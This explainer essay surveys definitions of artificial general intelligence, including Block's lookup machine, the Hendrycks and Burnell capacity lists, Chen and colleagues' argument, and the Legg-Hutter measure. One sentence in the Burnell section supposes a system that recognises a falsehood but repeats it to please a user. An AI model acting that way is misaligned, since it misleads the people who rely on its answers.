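# Which Cognitive Capacities Belong in a Definition of General Intelligence

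## What does it mean to put a capacity into a definition of general intelligence?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means, roughly, an AI system whose abilities are as broad as a human's. Researchers agree on that much and disagree about nearly everything more exact, including which abilities count. Language and mathematics appear in almost every account. Beyond them lie capacities that some writers treat as essential and others as optional or beside the point. (A capacity is something a system is able to do, whether or not it usually does it.)

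Much of the argument has been about four of these capacities. Instrumental rationality is skill at choosing means that serve one's goals, whatever those goals are. Causal reasoning is working out what causes what, including the effects of actions and what would have happened otherwise. Tool use is using something outside the system, such as an object, a calculator or a search engine, to reach a goal. Truth discrimination is the ability to tell true statements from false ones and to know when one cannot.

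### Where the term comes from

Psychologists studied general intelligence long before computer scientists did. Charles Spearman discovered in 1904 that people who do well on one cognitive test tend to do well on all the others, however different the tests look. A single statistical factor, called *g*, captures what the tests have in common. According to *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences* (Deary, Cox and Hill, 2021), *g* accounts for about 40% of the differences in people's scores, and nobody knows what causes it.

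The phrase "artificial general intelligence" first appeared in a 1997 paper about arms races, *Nanotechnology and International Security*, by Mark Gubrud. Gubrud meant systems that match or outdo the human brain in complexity and speed, reason with general knowledge, and can replace people in almost any industrial or military operation that calls for human intelligence. Such systems need not copy the brain, be "conscious", or have any other competence that their work does not require.

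Few people noticed Gubrud's paper. In 2001 or 2002, Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on human-level AI under the working title "Real AI", which Goertzel thought too controversial. Shane Legg, a former employee of Goertzel's, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence" without knowing of Gubrud's paper. In *Who coined the term "AGI"?*, Goertzel lists the echo of *g* as one of the term's strengths, but concedes that no real system will ever be totally general. The phrase became the name of a research field with Goertzel and Pennachin's *Artificial general intelligence* (2007). According to *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), the book's description of AGI included a reasonable degree of self-understanding and autonomous self-control. Gubrud would have included these only if the job required them, so the two earliest definitions differed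 on which capacities to include.

The resemblance to *g* can also mislead, because *g* describes how people differ from one another, whereas a definition of AGI has to specify what a mind must have to be generally intelligent at all.

### Why language and mathematics do not settle it

In humans, skill at arithmetic is a fair sign of wider ability, because people who score well on one test tend to score well on others. This doesn't hold for a pocket calculator, which is better at arithmetic than any human but can do nothing else.

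The pocket calculator is an old example of a system without general intelligence, and even optimists about present-day AI accept it. In February 2026 the philosophers Eddy Keming Chen and David Danks, the computer scientist Mikhail Belkin and the linguist Leon Bergen argued in the journal *Nature* that large language models (LLMs) already have general intelligence. An LLM is a neural network that learns to predict text and usually gets further training in following instructions and solving problems. In the passages quoted in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, Chen and colleagues name humans as the clear case of general intelligence and the pocket calculator as a clear case of its absence.

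The same caution applies to research-level mathematics. On November 20, 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 that bears on how the prime numbers are distributed. He had found it with Claude, Anthropic's LLM. The proof ran to 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that independent mathematicians confirmed the proof the next day with several proof-checkers. If general intelligence were defined by mathematical ability alone, that confirmation would have settled whether Claude has it. The question stayed open because the remaining doubts concern breadth, which no level of skill in one area can establish.

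Conversation once looked like a safer test than arithmetic, since a conversation can turn to any subject. Alan Turing's 1950 test relies on this. A judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. The test's weak point is that a simple program can fool the judge. Joseph Weizenbaum's program of the 1960s, about two hundred lines of code, imitated a psychiatrist by spotting keywords such as "father" and returning stock replies. Block recalls in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) that Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private.

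### Necessary condition, component, indicator

Someone might say that an AGI must have causal reasoning, that causal reasoning is part of intelligence, or that it is the mark of intelligence. These are three different claims, though they sound alike, and they need different evidence.

The difference between a necessary condition, a component and an indicator is easier to see in sport than in minds. Swimming is a *necessary condition* for completing a triathlon, because anyone who cannot finish the swim cannot complete the race, however fast they cycle or run. The discus is a *component* of the decathlon, where the score is the sum of points from ten events, so an athlete can make up for a poor throw with a good hurdles race. A low resting heart rate is an *indicator*, because it is good evidence that someone has the endurance for either contest but earns no points itself.

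To write the same distinction in symbols, let c₁, …, cₙ be a system's scores on n capacities. If capacity i is a necessary condition, the system is generally intelligent only if cᵢ reaches some threshold tᵢ. If capacity i is a component, cᵢ enters a total such as w₁c₁ + … + wₙcₙ, where the weights w set how much each capacity matters, and a high score on another capacity can make up for a low cᵢ. If capacity i is only an indicator, a high cᵢ makes general intelligence more probable, but cᵢ is not part of the definition.

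Whether a definition treats capacities as components or as necessary conditions can change whether a system counts as generally intelligent. Suppose a system scores 9, 9, 9 and 1 out of 10 on four capacities, and the pass mark is 5. If all four are components with equal weight, the system passes with an average of 7, but if all four are necessary conditions, it fails because one score is below 5.

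A single system that is plainly generally intelligent but lacks a capacity refutes the claim that the capacity is necessary for general intelligence. It does not refute the claim that the capacity is a component, since components are allowed to be missing. A capacity stops being a useful indicator when it no longer correlates with intelligence, which often happens in a new population. Arithmetic was a decent indicator among people but became useless once calculators existed. Any capacity that indicates intelligence in humans could likewise fail to indicate it in machines.

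Psychologists have a similar unresolved debate about *g* itself. The usual view is that *g* is a real attribute that causes people's test scores, so each score is an indicator of it. Conway, Kovacs and colleagues (2021), in *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence*, defend the opposite view, that *g* is a consequence of different tests drawing on overlapping sets of mental processes. On this view, the scores correlate without a single general ability causing them. Their model also implies that a single test question can allow some weaknesses to be offset but not others. If a puzzle needs both spatial skill and attention, one spatial process can compensate for another, but no amount of spatial skill can compensate for a failure of attention.

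### What a candidate should have to pass

A list of capacities grows easily without entry requirements. *What General Intelligence Requires* (Bakshi, 2026), a paper by an attorney in New Delhi, began with thirty candidate requirements and used four tests to cut them to twenty-three. To stay on the list, a requirement must hold for any general intelligence, not just for humans. It must not follow from another entry. It must belong to a level of description (computational, evolutionary, legal or economic) that no other entry covers. At least two independent research traditions must support it.

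The first of these matters most and is the hardest to apply. Humans are the only uncontested example of general intelligence, so the field has, as Bakshi puts it, a sample of one, and everything humans share looks like a requirement. All humans sleep, for example, yet nobody includes sleep in the definition. The sample can't justify leaving it out, so that takes an argument that a mind could do the same things without sleeping.

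Bakshi relies on the necessity test to avoid defining general intelligence as whatever humans have. Under this test, a requirement stays only if a system without it would fail across some substantial class of tasks. The test is the right one, but applying it takes evidence, and most of Bakshi's comes from anthropology, law and economics, which all study humans. If two traditions agree because both observed people, their agreement is not independent evidence about machines. An argument that no system of any kind could succeed at the tasks without the capacity would be stronger support. Burnell and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, are more cautious. They build their list from research on human cognition but treat it as a starting point, because some human traits are probably irrelevant to machines and machines probably have processes that humans lack.

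Independence between capacities matters because it prevents double counting. If causal reasoning turned out to be the same capacity as planning, a definition that included both would give planning twice its proper weight.

A third test, which Bakshi does not list, is whether anyone can measure the capacity. Burnell and colleagues leave creativity out of their ten faculties because a creative product has to be both new and good, and judgments of what is good are subjective and vary from field to field. They add that newness and quality may be features of intelligent behaviour in general, in which case creativity also fails the independence test. They keep the parts of creativity they can test, such as the ability to switch between ways of thinking. Measurability is a fair requirement for a definition that people mean to use, but it doesn't show what intelligence consists of, since a capacity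 might be indispensable even if no existing test can measure it.

Some philosophers doubt that such a definition can succeed. The blog post *Turing cycles* (2026), a response to Chen and colleagues, calls human-level intelligence a "grab bag of abilities" and warns against treating it as one thing. If that is right, the claim that any particular capacity is necessary is hard to defend, because a grab bag that loses an item is still a grab bag. A capacity can still count as a component of general intelligence, but its weight then reflects the purposes of whoever assigns it more than a fact about minds.

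### Behaviour or process

For every capacity on the list, a definition can describe only what a system does, or also how the system does it. Burnell and colleagues do the former, which lets them compare systems of any design without settling how each one works inside. Block made the classic argument against defining a capacity only by what a system does.

Block begins with the strongest version of the behavioural view, which defines intelligence as the capacity to produce sensible replies to any sequence of remarks. Defining it as a capacity avoids the easy objections, because a paralysed person or a clever person playing dumb still has the capacity. Block then describes a machine that also has it.

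Block imagines a machine that holds a conversation only by looking up stored replies. Because English has a finite number of words, the number of different series of sentences that a typist could get through in an hour is vast but finite. A large team of programmers picks out every series that reads as a conversation in which one side talks sense, and stores them all on tape. When the judge types a sentence, A, the machine finds the stored conversations that start with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B. The judge replies with C, and the machine finds the conversations that start with A, B, C, picks one and types the fourth sentence. It can continue like this for the full hour, whatever the judge types. Block says the machine has "the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a good pun, the credit belongs to whichever programmer thought of it.

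Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the processing that produces it, a doctrine he calls psychologism. The doctrine rules out at least one kind of processing, but it does not require processing like ours. Block imagines Martians who talk, trade and write journal articles as we do but whose psychology works quite differently, and he thinks it would be chauvinism to deny that they are intelligent.

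Block himself calculates that nobody could build his machine. If there are 10¹⁵ meaningful twenty-word sentences and an hour's conversation contains a hundred sentences, the tape must hold (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe. He argues that the machine still refutes the definition, because a definition makes a claim about what a word means, and a merely conceivable counterexample is enough to refute such a claim. One could amend the definition to require that the system avoid any such combinatorial explosion when searching for a reply, but that is a condition on inner workings, so anyone who adds it concedes Block's point.

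Block answers the objection that he is just giving "intelligence" a new meaning by describing a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once and does well against both by relaying each one's moves to the other. Once we learn the trick, we stop admiring his chess, and that judgment uses the ordinary meaning of "intelligence". A later article, *Behaviorism and psychologism*, disagrees with Block and holds that the lookup machine's linguistic behaviour, not its inner process, shows that it lacks intelligence.

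The argument came up again in 2026. Chen and colleagues start from an informal definition of general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can do. In the comments at Daily Nous, the philosopher Tim Maudlin objected that this "fails immediately as a definition", since a large enough lookup table could do any task that runs through a keyboard. Chen and colleagues have a reply to demands that we examine a system's inner workings. They argue that we credit other people with understanding based on their conversation and problem-solving, without looking inside their heads, and that fairness requires the same treatment for machines.

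Maudlin answers that we never judge by behaviour alone. When we judge a person, we also know that they have a human brain and are not getting the answers from a phone, and this knowledge supports the inference that they are doing something like what we do. He compares this to buying fruit, where a glance is normally enough to tell that an apple grew on a tree, but not in a shop that might be stocking imitations. Vannacci (2026), in *AI and the human mind*, a letter to *Nature*, argues that engineers know the mechanism that generates an LLM's text, and that this mechanism explains the behaviour without any appeal to understanding.

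Vannacci's version is too strict, because people would not stop being intelligent if neuroscientists fully explained how brains generate speech. Maudlin's version is better because it concerns evidence. What we know about a system's origins should affect how much we infer from its behaviour. This does not show that LLMs lack intelligence, though. Maudlin cites LLMs as proof that an unintelligent system can produce good output without being larger than the universe, but that assumes LLMs are unintelligent, which is the point in dispute. Block's machine is judged unintelligent because somebody else worked out every reply in advance. Nobody had worked out a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in advance, so whatever Claude contributed to finding one, it did not retrieve the proof from a store of finished answers.

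Good performance still does not guarantee intelligence by definition, but it is an indicator of intelligence, and a strong one when a lookup table is ruled out. Each of the four capacities can therefore be defined by performance or by the process behind it. Chen and colleagues hold that a system has a world model, an internal picture of its surroundings that it can use for prediction, if it can correctly answer questions about what would happen if circumstances were different. On a process reading, correct answers are only evidence of a world model, and the system must also reach them by using some representation of causes. The same two readings apply to truth discrimination. A table that lists the right verdict for each of a million statements would get a perfect score on those statements, but on the process reading it would not be telling truth from falsehood.

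## Which of the four capacities do published definitions include?

According to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a survey two decades ago had already found more than seventy definitions of intelligence in the technical literature. Of the definitions that matter most in current arguments about AGI, some name a result that a system must achieve, such as doing most paid work, without specifying the abilities required. Others list the abilities. A list shows directly whether a definition includes tool use or causal reasoning, whereas a definition based on a result can require a capacity without naming it.

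### Definitions that name a result

The best-known definition of this kind is in OpenAI's 2018 charter, which defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". In *AGI 怎样才算真的来了？* ("When will AGI really have arrived?"), 吴 (2026) takes this to mean that a system must cover a wide range of work, do it better than people, and run with a high degree of autonomy. The definition does not require consciousness, emotion or humanlike thinking.

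None of the four capacities appears by name, but a system would probably need all of them to meet the standard. Doctors choose treatments by their likely effects, accountants depend on software, and lawyers have to tell real precedents from invented ones. The word "autonomous" comes closest to naming a capacity, because a system that works for days without instructions has to work out for itself how to reach its goal. These are inferences from present-day jobs, and a different mix of jobs would require a different mix of capacities.

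Surveys of experts often use a less demanding definition. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes "high-level machine intelligence" as AI that could do most human jobs at least as well as an ordinary person. Some forecasters prefer a stricter definition, which requires AI to match specialists and be able to automate almost all cognitive work that people do remotely. The choice particularly affects tool use, because remote work requires a lot of software but no physical tools such as hammers or scalpels.

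Google DeepMind's "Levels of AGI" paper of 2023 ranks systems by how well they perform and how broad they are. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), the paper reviewed nine earlier definitions and case studies, dating from the 1950s to 2023, before proposing its own. Under its definition, physical abilities make a system more general but are not a prerequisite. A general system must, however, manage metacognitive tasks, which involve managing one's own thinking, such as learning new skills. Knowing what one doesn't know is also metacognition, so the definition arguably includes part of truth discrimination. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) criticised the breadth scale for having only two values, narrow and general, and proposed five grades instead. Todd, in *Do we already have AGI?*, finds the requirement of "a wide range" of tasks too vague and prefers a list.

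Definitions by result are useful because people can apply them without a theory of the mind, and because they track something people care about for its own sake. But commercial success is a poor measure of intelligence. OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly considered defining AGI as an AI that can generate $100 billion in profit. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) objects that the iPhone earns billions without being generally intelligent.

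A definition based on economic output also doesn't show why a system failed. Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026) ("GPT-6 is already this strong, so why do we still refuse to call it AGI?") describes a small shop in San Francisco run autonomously by an AI. The AI fell behind on the rent, approved staff leave blindly and lost $62,000 in four months. This counts as a failure under an economic definition, but someone with a list of capacities could also ask whether the system misjudged the effects of its decisions, believed something false about its finances, or understood its position and still chose badly.

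A definition by result can at least be applied, but some claims about AGI come without any definition. When OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the company's president, Greg Brockman, spoke of "the AGI era", and Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, declared that AGI had arrived. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that neither man specified a definition, a test or a standard of evidence. According to Huxiu, Brockman told reporters that the term no longer affected OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft and was now more of a guiding idea.

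### Ten domains from human testing

Lists of abilities go back to the beginning of the field. The description in Goertzel and Pennachin's 2007 book includes the self-understanding and self-control mentioned earlier, as well as solving complex problems in a variety of contexts and learning to solve problems that the system did not know about when it was created. Self-control overlaps with instrumental rationality, and self-understanding with knowing one's limits, but the description does not include causes or tools.

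Hendrycks and colleagues give a far more detailed definition. Their standard is the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult", which they measure with a long series of tests, scored from 0% to 100%. They chose this standard to measure mental ability instead of economic output, and they exclude physical skills such as movement and touch.

Their list comes from Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, a classification of human mental abilities named after the psychologists Raymond Cattell, John Horn and John Carroll. The evidence for it comes from more than a century of factor analysis. Researchers give many different tests to many people and look for scores that rise and fall together, which suggests that those tests measure a shared ability. CHC theory arranges these abilities in a hierarchy: general intelligence divides into broad abilities, such as visual processing, and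 each of those divides into narrow ones, such as spatial scanning. Almost all the major intelligence tests that clinicians give to individuals now follow this structure, whether or not their makers say so.

The framework has ten domains based on the broad abilities, each worth 10% of the total. In people, tests of reasoning on unfamiliar problems predict performance on other tasks well. Hendrycks and colleagues see no guarantee that the same holds for AI, so they give reasoning no more weight than the other domains.

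They scored two of OpenAI's models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025:

| Domain (maximum 10%) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
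| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

The framework's website gives no scores for models later than GPT-5, and at least one of GPT-5's zeros looks out of date. GPT-5 scored zero on adaptation, the ability to work out an unstated rule from feedback and drop it when the rule changes. Hendrycks and colleagues describe that item as related to ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark in which a system explores unfamiliar environments without instructions. AGI Society reports that a year later, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with the organisers' standard software and 99.9% with an adapter that preserved the model's reasoning between requests.

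Only two lines of the framework correspond directly to any of the four capacities. One is planning, which is part of instrumental rationality. It is worth 1% and is listed under on-the-spot reasoning. To earn the point, a system must score at least 90% on each of two sets of planning problems. A typical problem is to plan a fourteen-day trip through three European cities, with a fixed number of days in each, direct flights between only some of them, and a friend to meet in Bucharest between days 10 and 14. GPT-4 failed and GPT-5 passed. This tests only a small part of instrumental rationality, because the goal and constraints are given and the system never has to deal with a plan that goes wrong.

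The other line is avoiding hallucination, which is worth 4% and is part of long-term memory retrieval. A hallucination is a plausible falsehood that a language model states with confidence. The system must have a hallucination rate below 5% on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, without a search engine or other tools. One example question is about the key strategy behind Napoleon's victory in his South African campaign, and the right answer is that he never fought there. Both models scored zero on this line.

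Treating falsehood as a fault of memory covers only part of truth discrimination, because people also have to judge claims their memory can't help with, such as a stranger's story or a surprising experimental result. The test also doesn't separate what a system can do from what it tends to do. A model might detect that it lacks an answer but fail the test because its training rewarded guessing. If the rule is read literally, a model that declined to answer every question would pass because it would state no falsehoods.

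The framework does not score causal reasoning separately, though several items involve it. The commonsense items include predicting what happens when someone drops a glass bottle on concrete, but a system can answer that from memory, and even GPT-4 got full marks for common sense. Another item tests whether a system can tell if a short video is physically possible. The framework describes induction as discovering the rules that determine how a phenomenon behaves, which sounds causal, but it tests induction with Raven's Progressive Matrices, where one picks the shape that completes a pattern. Adaptation is closer to causal reasoning, because the system has to try something and learn from the result, but it counts for 1% of the score.

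Tool use isn't listed either. The closest item, under speed, tests how many circles the system can draw with a mouse in twenty seconds. Hendrycks and colleagues are suspicious of tools. They call it a "capability contortion" when a system searches the internet to make up for unreliable memory, because this hides the weakness.

These gaps probably come from the way psychologists built CHC theory. Factor analysis can find an ability only if some test measures it and people differ on it. Intelligence tests traditionally put one person in a room with a set of problems and no equipment, so factor analysis was unlikely to find skill with equipment. Nearly every adult knows that pushing a cup off a table makes it fall, and factor analysis can't detect an ability that everyone shares. Such an ability could still be essential to a mind, so the absence of causal reasoning from CHC theory is weak evidence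 that general intelligence can do without it.

The scoring also makes every item a necessary condition, even though adding the items into a total suggests that they are components. Only a score of 100% counts as AGI, so strength on one item cannot make up for weakness on another. A deaf adult who communicates in sign language would lose most or all of the 10% for auditory processing but is plainly generally intelligent. Hendrycks and colleagues concede that 100% describes someone with mastery of every tested dimension, which is more than a college education provides. A score of 100% is therefore better read as sufficient for general intelligence than as necessary for it.

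In exchange, anyone can grade a system against the tests, dispute a particular mark and see where the system is weak. The paper recommends publishing the whole profile with the total, because a system could score 90% and still be unable to store new memories. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) re-scores the same two profiles by a stricter rule under which strong domains cannot hide weak ones. *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) raises a more basic objection to all definitions of this type: a collection of narrow abilities is not obviously general intelligence, and no list of them is ever complete.

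### A taxonomy with room for all four

Burnell and colleagues published their list in March 2026, five months after Hendrycks and colleagues, and it covers all four capacities. They drew on research beyond intelligence testing, including brain imaging, laboratory experiments and studies of patients, which may be why their list omits less than the earlier one. Eight of their ten faculties are basic: perception, generation, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition and executive functions. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of the basic ones. The authors divide each faculty into more specific abilities.

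Tool use comes under generation, the faculty for producing outputs, along with controlling a body and operating a computer. The definition of tool use is broad, covering external objects, systems and resources that help in pursuing a goal. But generation covers only the execution of an action. Burnell and colleagues give the example of a tennis player who sees exactly which shot to play but hits the ball into the net. On this scheme, typing a well-formed search query is tool use, while realising that a search would help belongs to planning or metacognition. A test of tool use alone could therefore miss the ability to recognise when a tool would help, which takes more intelligence than operating it.

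The taxonomy lists causal reasoning as "causal problem solving", two levels down within problem solving, beside reasoning about space and time. It lists knowledge of causes separately under memory, and designing experiments under "knowledge discovery". It divides the reasoning faculty into five kinds (deductive, inductive, abductive, analogical and mathematical), none of which is causal reasoning. The closest is abduction, which is inference to the most likely explanation. The taxonomy thus treats causal reasoning as general reasoning applied to everyday questions about causes. If conclusions about causes require something that the other kinds of reasoning cannot supply, this placement is wrong and causal reasoning should be one of the basic abilities.

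Truth discrimination has moved from memory to metacognition. The relevant entries are confidence calibration (estimating accurately how likely one is to be right), error monitoring (noticing one's own mistakes), knowledge of one's limitations, and judging where a piece of information came from. Metacognition is a better category for knowing when one cannot tell whether a statement is true, but it covers less of the ability to sort true statements from false ones. A system that knows very little could still be perfectly calibrated if it correctly reported low confidence in nearly all its answers. Sorting true statements from false ones depends on memory and reasoning, and no single entry measures that ability.

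Instrumental rationality falls mainly under executive functions, which include planning, resisting habitual responses and resolving conflicts between goals. Burnell and colleagues also include setting goals. That goes beyond instrumental rationality, which is only choosing means to goals one already has.

They separate all of this from what they call propensities, meaning what a system tends to do, such as how much risk it takes or how far it acts on human values. A system that can recognise a falsehood but repeats it to please a user loses no marks for metacognition. The list therefore includes the ability to deceive, under social skills, with a warning that it may be harmful, but omits honesty, which is a tendency. The separation is right in principle, since a person who lies has not become less intelligent, but it is harder in practice because a tester sees only what the system does and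 has to work out whether a wrong answer came from inability or from habit.

Burnell and colleagues propose comparing each system with a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school and reporting, for each faculty, the percentage of the sample that the system outperforms. This partly answers an objection in *The Relativity of AGI* (2026), which argues that "human-level" has no clear reference point because people differ so much in education, culture and access to tools. A percentile within a known sample is a definite quantity, but someone still has to decide which percentile is high enough.

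Burnell and colleagues state that a system that lags behind humans in even one of their taxonomy's ten faculties cannot match the generality of human intelligence, so each faculty is close to a necessary condition. The four capacities, however, are mostly entries within a faculty. If testers average the tasks, which Burnell and colleagues mention as the simplest option, causal reasoning is a component but not a necessary condition, because a system could make up for poor causal problem solving with excellent mathematics, which also counts towards problem solving.

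The taxonomy is so broad that much of it has no good tests yet. The paper shows profiles of three hypothetical systems but does not score any real ones. When Google announced the framework, Burnell and colleagues offered $200,000 in prizes for new tests of the five faculties with the largest gaps in evaluation. The five included metacognition and executive functions, so the entries for truth discrimination and instrumental rationality were among the hardest to use.

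### Striking requirements off the list

By contrast, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) argue in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* that general intelligence requires much less than people demand of machines, and that current LLMs already have it. According to Johnson's account for the University of California, their definition requires both breadth and depth. Breadth is ability across several domains, such as mathematics, language, science, practical reasoning and creative work, and depth is strong performance in those domains, not just superficial acquaintance with them.

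Much of the argument is about what general intelligence does not require. It does not require perfection, since human experts have gaps even in their own subjects. It does not require mastery of everything, since no individual has that. No human, for example, can control eight arms independently as an octopus does. It does not have to work like a brain or exceed human ability. Speed, efficiency and profit may result from intelligence but are not part of it, which rules out definitions like OpenAI's.

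Chen and colleagues describe three tiers of evidence for general intelligence instead of a single test. None of the performances in these tiers is a necessary condition. The first tier, Turing's, is basic literacy and adequate conversation. In a March 2025 study that Johnson cites, judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time. The second tier is expert performance, such as gold medals in academic olympiads and PhD-level problem solving in several fields, together with competent practical and creative reasoning. The third is revolutionary scientific discovery, which few humans ever achieve. In February 2026, Chen and colleagues judged that the best LLMs had reached the first two tiers.

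Chen and colleagues treat the four capacities differently. On causes, they do not dispute that a mind needs a world model, and they argue that LLMs show they have one by answering questions about what would happen if things were different. They do not require goals. In passages that Daily Nous quotes, they grant that LLMs do not form independent goals, and compare them to the Oracle of Delphi, which would count as intelligent if it answered accurately whenever someone consulted it. They also say that hallucination does not disqualify a system, since people have false memories and biases and often assert them confidently. They do not mention tool use as a requirement, and they regard bodily skill as separable from intelligence, citing the physicist Stephen Hawking.

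The argument about error shows that a generally intelligent system can make mistakes, but not that it could lack any ability to tell truth from falsehood, because the humans in the comparison, for all their biases, are right about most ordinary matters. The oracle is a good counterexample to the claim that intelligence requires goals of one's own. But people would ask it practical questions, such as how to win a war or end a famine, and answering them accurately would take a great deal of skill in matching means to ends. Chen and colleagues therefore give a reason to leave autonomy out of the definition, but not instrumental rationality.

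Philosophers raised other objections in the comments at Daily Nous. Will Conner suggested that any generally intelligent system must be able to form new goals in response to new situations and pursue them adaptively, and complained that Chen and colleagues use the oracle comparison to assert the opposite without arguing for it. Daniel Story pointed out that they are inconsistent, because they start by defining general intelligence as the ability to do "almost all" human cognitive tasks, which takes humans as the measure, yet call it anthropocentric to include tasks that involve the body. His objection is fair, although "almost" leaves them some room. *Turing cycles* adds that they slide from "general intelligence" to "AGI". The shift matters because many readers now associate AGI with replacing workers, and the paper's argument doesn't show that LLMs can do that.

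Chen and colleagues' approach guards against asking more of machines than of people, which neither of the long lists fully does, but it provides less detail. Someone told only that a system is generally intelligent would not learn which abilities it lacks, and two people could accept that verdict while disagreeing about all four capacities.

| Definition | Instrumental rationality | Causal reasoning | Tool use | Truth discrimination |
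|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goertzel and Pennachin's book (2007) | Implied by self-control and problem solving | Absent | Absent | Partly implied by self-understanding |
| OpenAI's charter (2018) | Implied, mainly by autonomy | Implied by the work | Implied by the work | Implied by the work |
| "Levels of AGI" (2023) | Implied by the range of tasks | Implied by the range of tasks | Implied by the range of tasks; no body needed | Partly implied by metacognitive tasks |
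| Hendrycks and colleagues | Planning (1%), under on-the-spot reasoning | No line; traces in common sense, video and adaptation items | No line | Avoiding hallucination (4%), under memory retrieval |
| Burnell and colleagues | Goal setting and planning, under executive functions | Causal problem solving, under problem solving | Under action generation | Calibration and error monitoring, under metacognition |
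| Chen and colleagues | Practical reasoning counts as evidence; independent goals not required | Answering counterfactual questions is enough for a world model | Not a stated requirement | Hallucination does not disqualify |

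## Is general intelligence the same thing as skill at reaching goals?

Instrumental rationality is only a small part of the published lists, but another tradition makes it the whole definition of general intelligence. On that view, general intelligence means being good at reaching goals in many kinds of circumstances, and memory, language or causal reasoning count only to the extent that they help with this.

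### A measure built from environments and rewards

The best-known version of the view is a formula from *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007), which condenses definitions of intelligence from psychologists and AI researchers into one: "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Shane Legg also suggested the phrase "artificial general intelligence". An agent here is anything that receives information and acts on it. An environment is whatever the agent has to deal with, such as a coin-guessing game or a city.

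Legg and Hutter discuss a definition of intelligence, signed by 52 experts, that lists reasoning, planning, solving problems, abstract thinking and learning from experience. They agree that an agent without one of these would succeed in fewer environments, but they regard intelligence as the *effect* of such capacities. On their view, a mind that got the same results by means no human has would be just as intelligent, so no capacity is necessary by definition. If an agent needs causal reasoning to do well in a wide range of environments, that is a fact about agents and environments that has to be proved. A later theorem linking capable agents to causal models is an attempt to prove it.

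To turn the sentence into mathematics, they needed a way of giving an agent a goal. One can tell a person what to do, but not a dog, and not most machines. Legg and Hutter therefore borrow from animal training. Along with its observations, the agent receives a number, the reward, and its task is to collect as much reward as it can. The tester can attach the reward to winning a game, solving a puzzle or anything else, so one fixed instruction can stand in for any goal. The measure is then

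Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in the set E.

The symbols mean the following:

- π is the agent, written as a rule that takes everything that has happened so far and gives the probability of each possible next action.
- μ is an environment, written as a rule that gives the probability of each next observation and reward.
- E is the set of all environments whose probabilities a computer could calculate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
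- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment, a number from 0 to 1.
- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity, because a short loop prints it. A random string of the same length has high complexity.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment. Each extra bit of complexity halves it.
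- Υ(π) is the agent's universal intelligence.

The environments must be weighted, because infinitely many of them cannot all count equally and still give a finite total. Legg and Hutter give simpler environments more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis consistent with the data. For example, when an intelligence test asks what follows 2, 4, 6, 8, the expected answer is 10, even though the polynomial 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 fits the same four numbers and gives 58. When simpler environments count more, agents that favor simple explanations do better on average.

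Their second example shows the difference between a good choice and a lucky one. A man lays twenty $10 notes on a table and asks about each in turn, "Yes or no?" You get the note only if you say yes. By the thirteenth note, any sensible person is saying yes every time, but the man has privately decided to shoot anyone who says yes to that one. A dim player who never noticed the pattern might say no and live. The intelligent choice is the one most likely to succeed given what the player knows, which is how most people understand instrumental rationality.

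A toy case shows how the weighting works. Suppose there are only three environments, with complexities of 1, 2 and 3 bits.

| Environment | Weight | Agent A's reward | Agent B's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplest | 1/2 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Middle | 1/4 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Most complex | 1/8 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| **Weighted total** | | **0.5125** | **0.4375** |

Agent A scores 0.45 + 0.05 + 0.0125 = 0.5125, and Agent B scores 0.5 × 0.875 = 0.4375. A therefore counts as more intelligent, although B does better in two of the three environments and has the higher unweighted average (0.5 against 0.4). The simplest environment carries more than half of the total weight, so A's high score there makes up for its near-failure in the other two. In the terms used earlier, each environment is a component but not a necessary condition.

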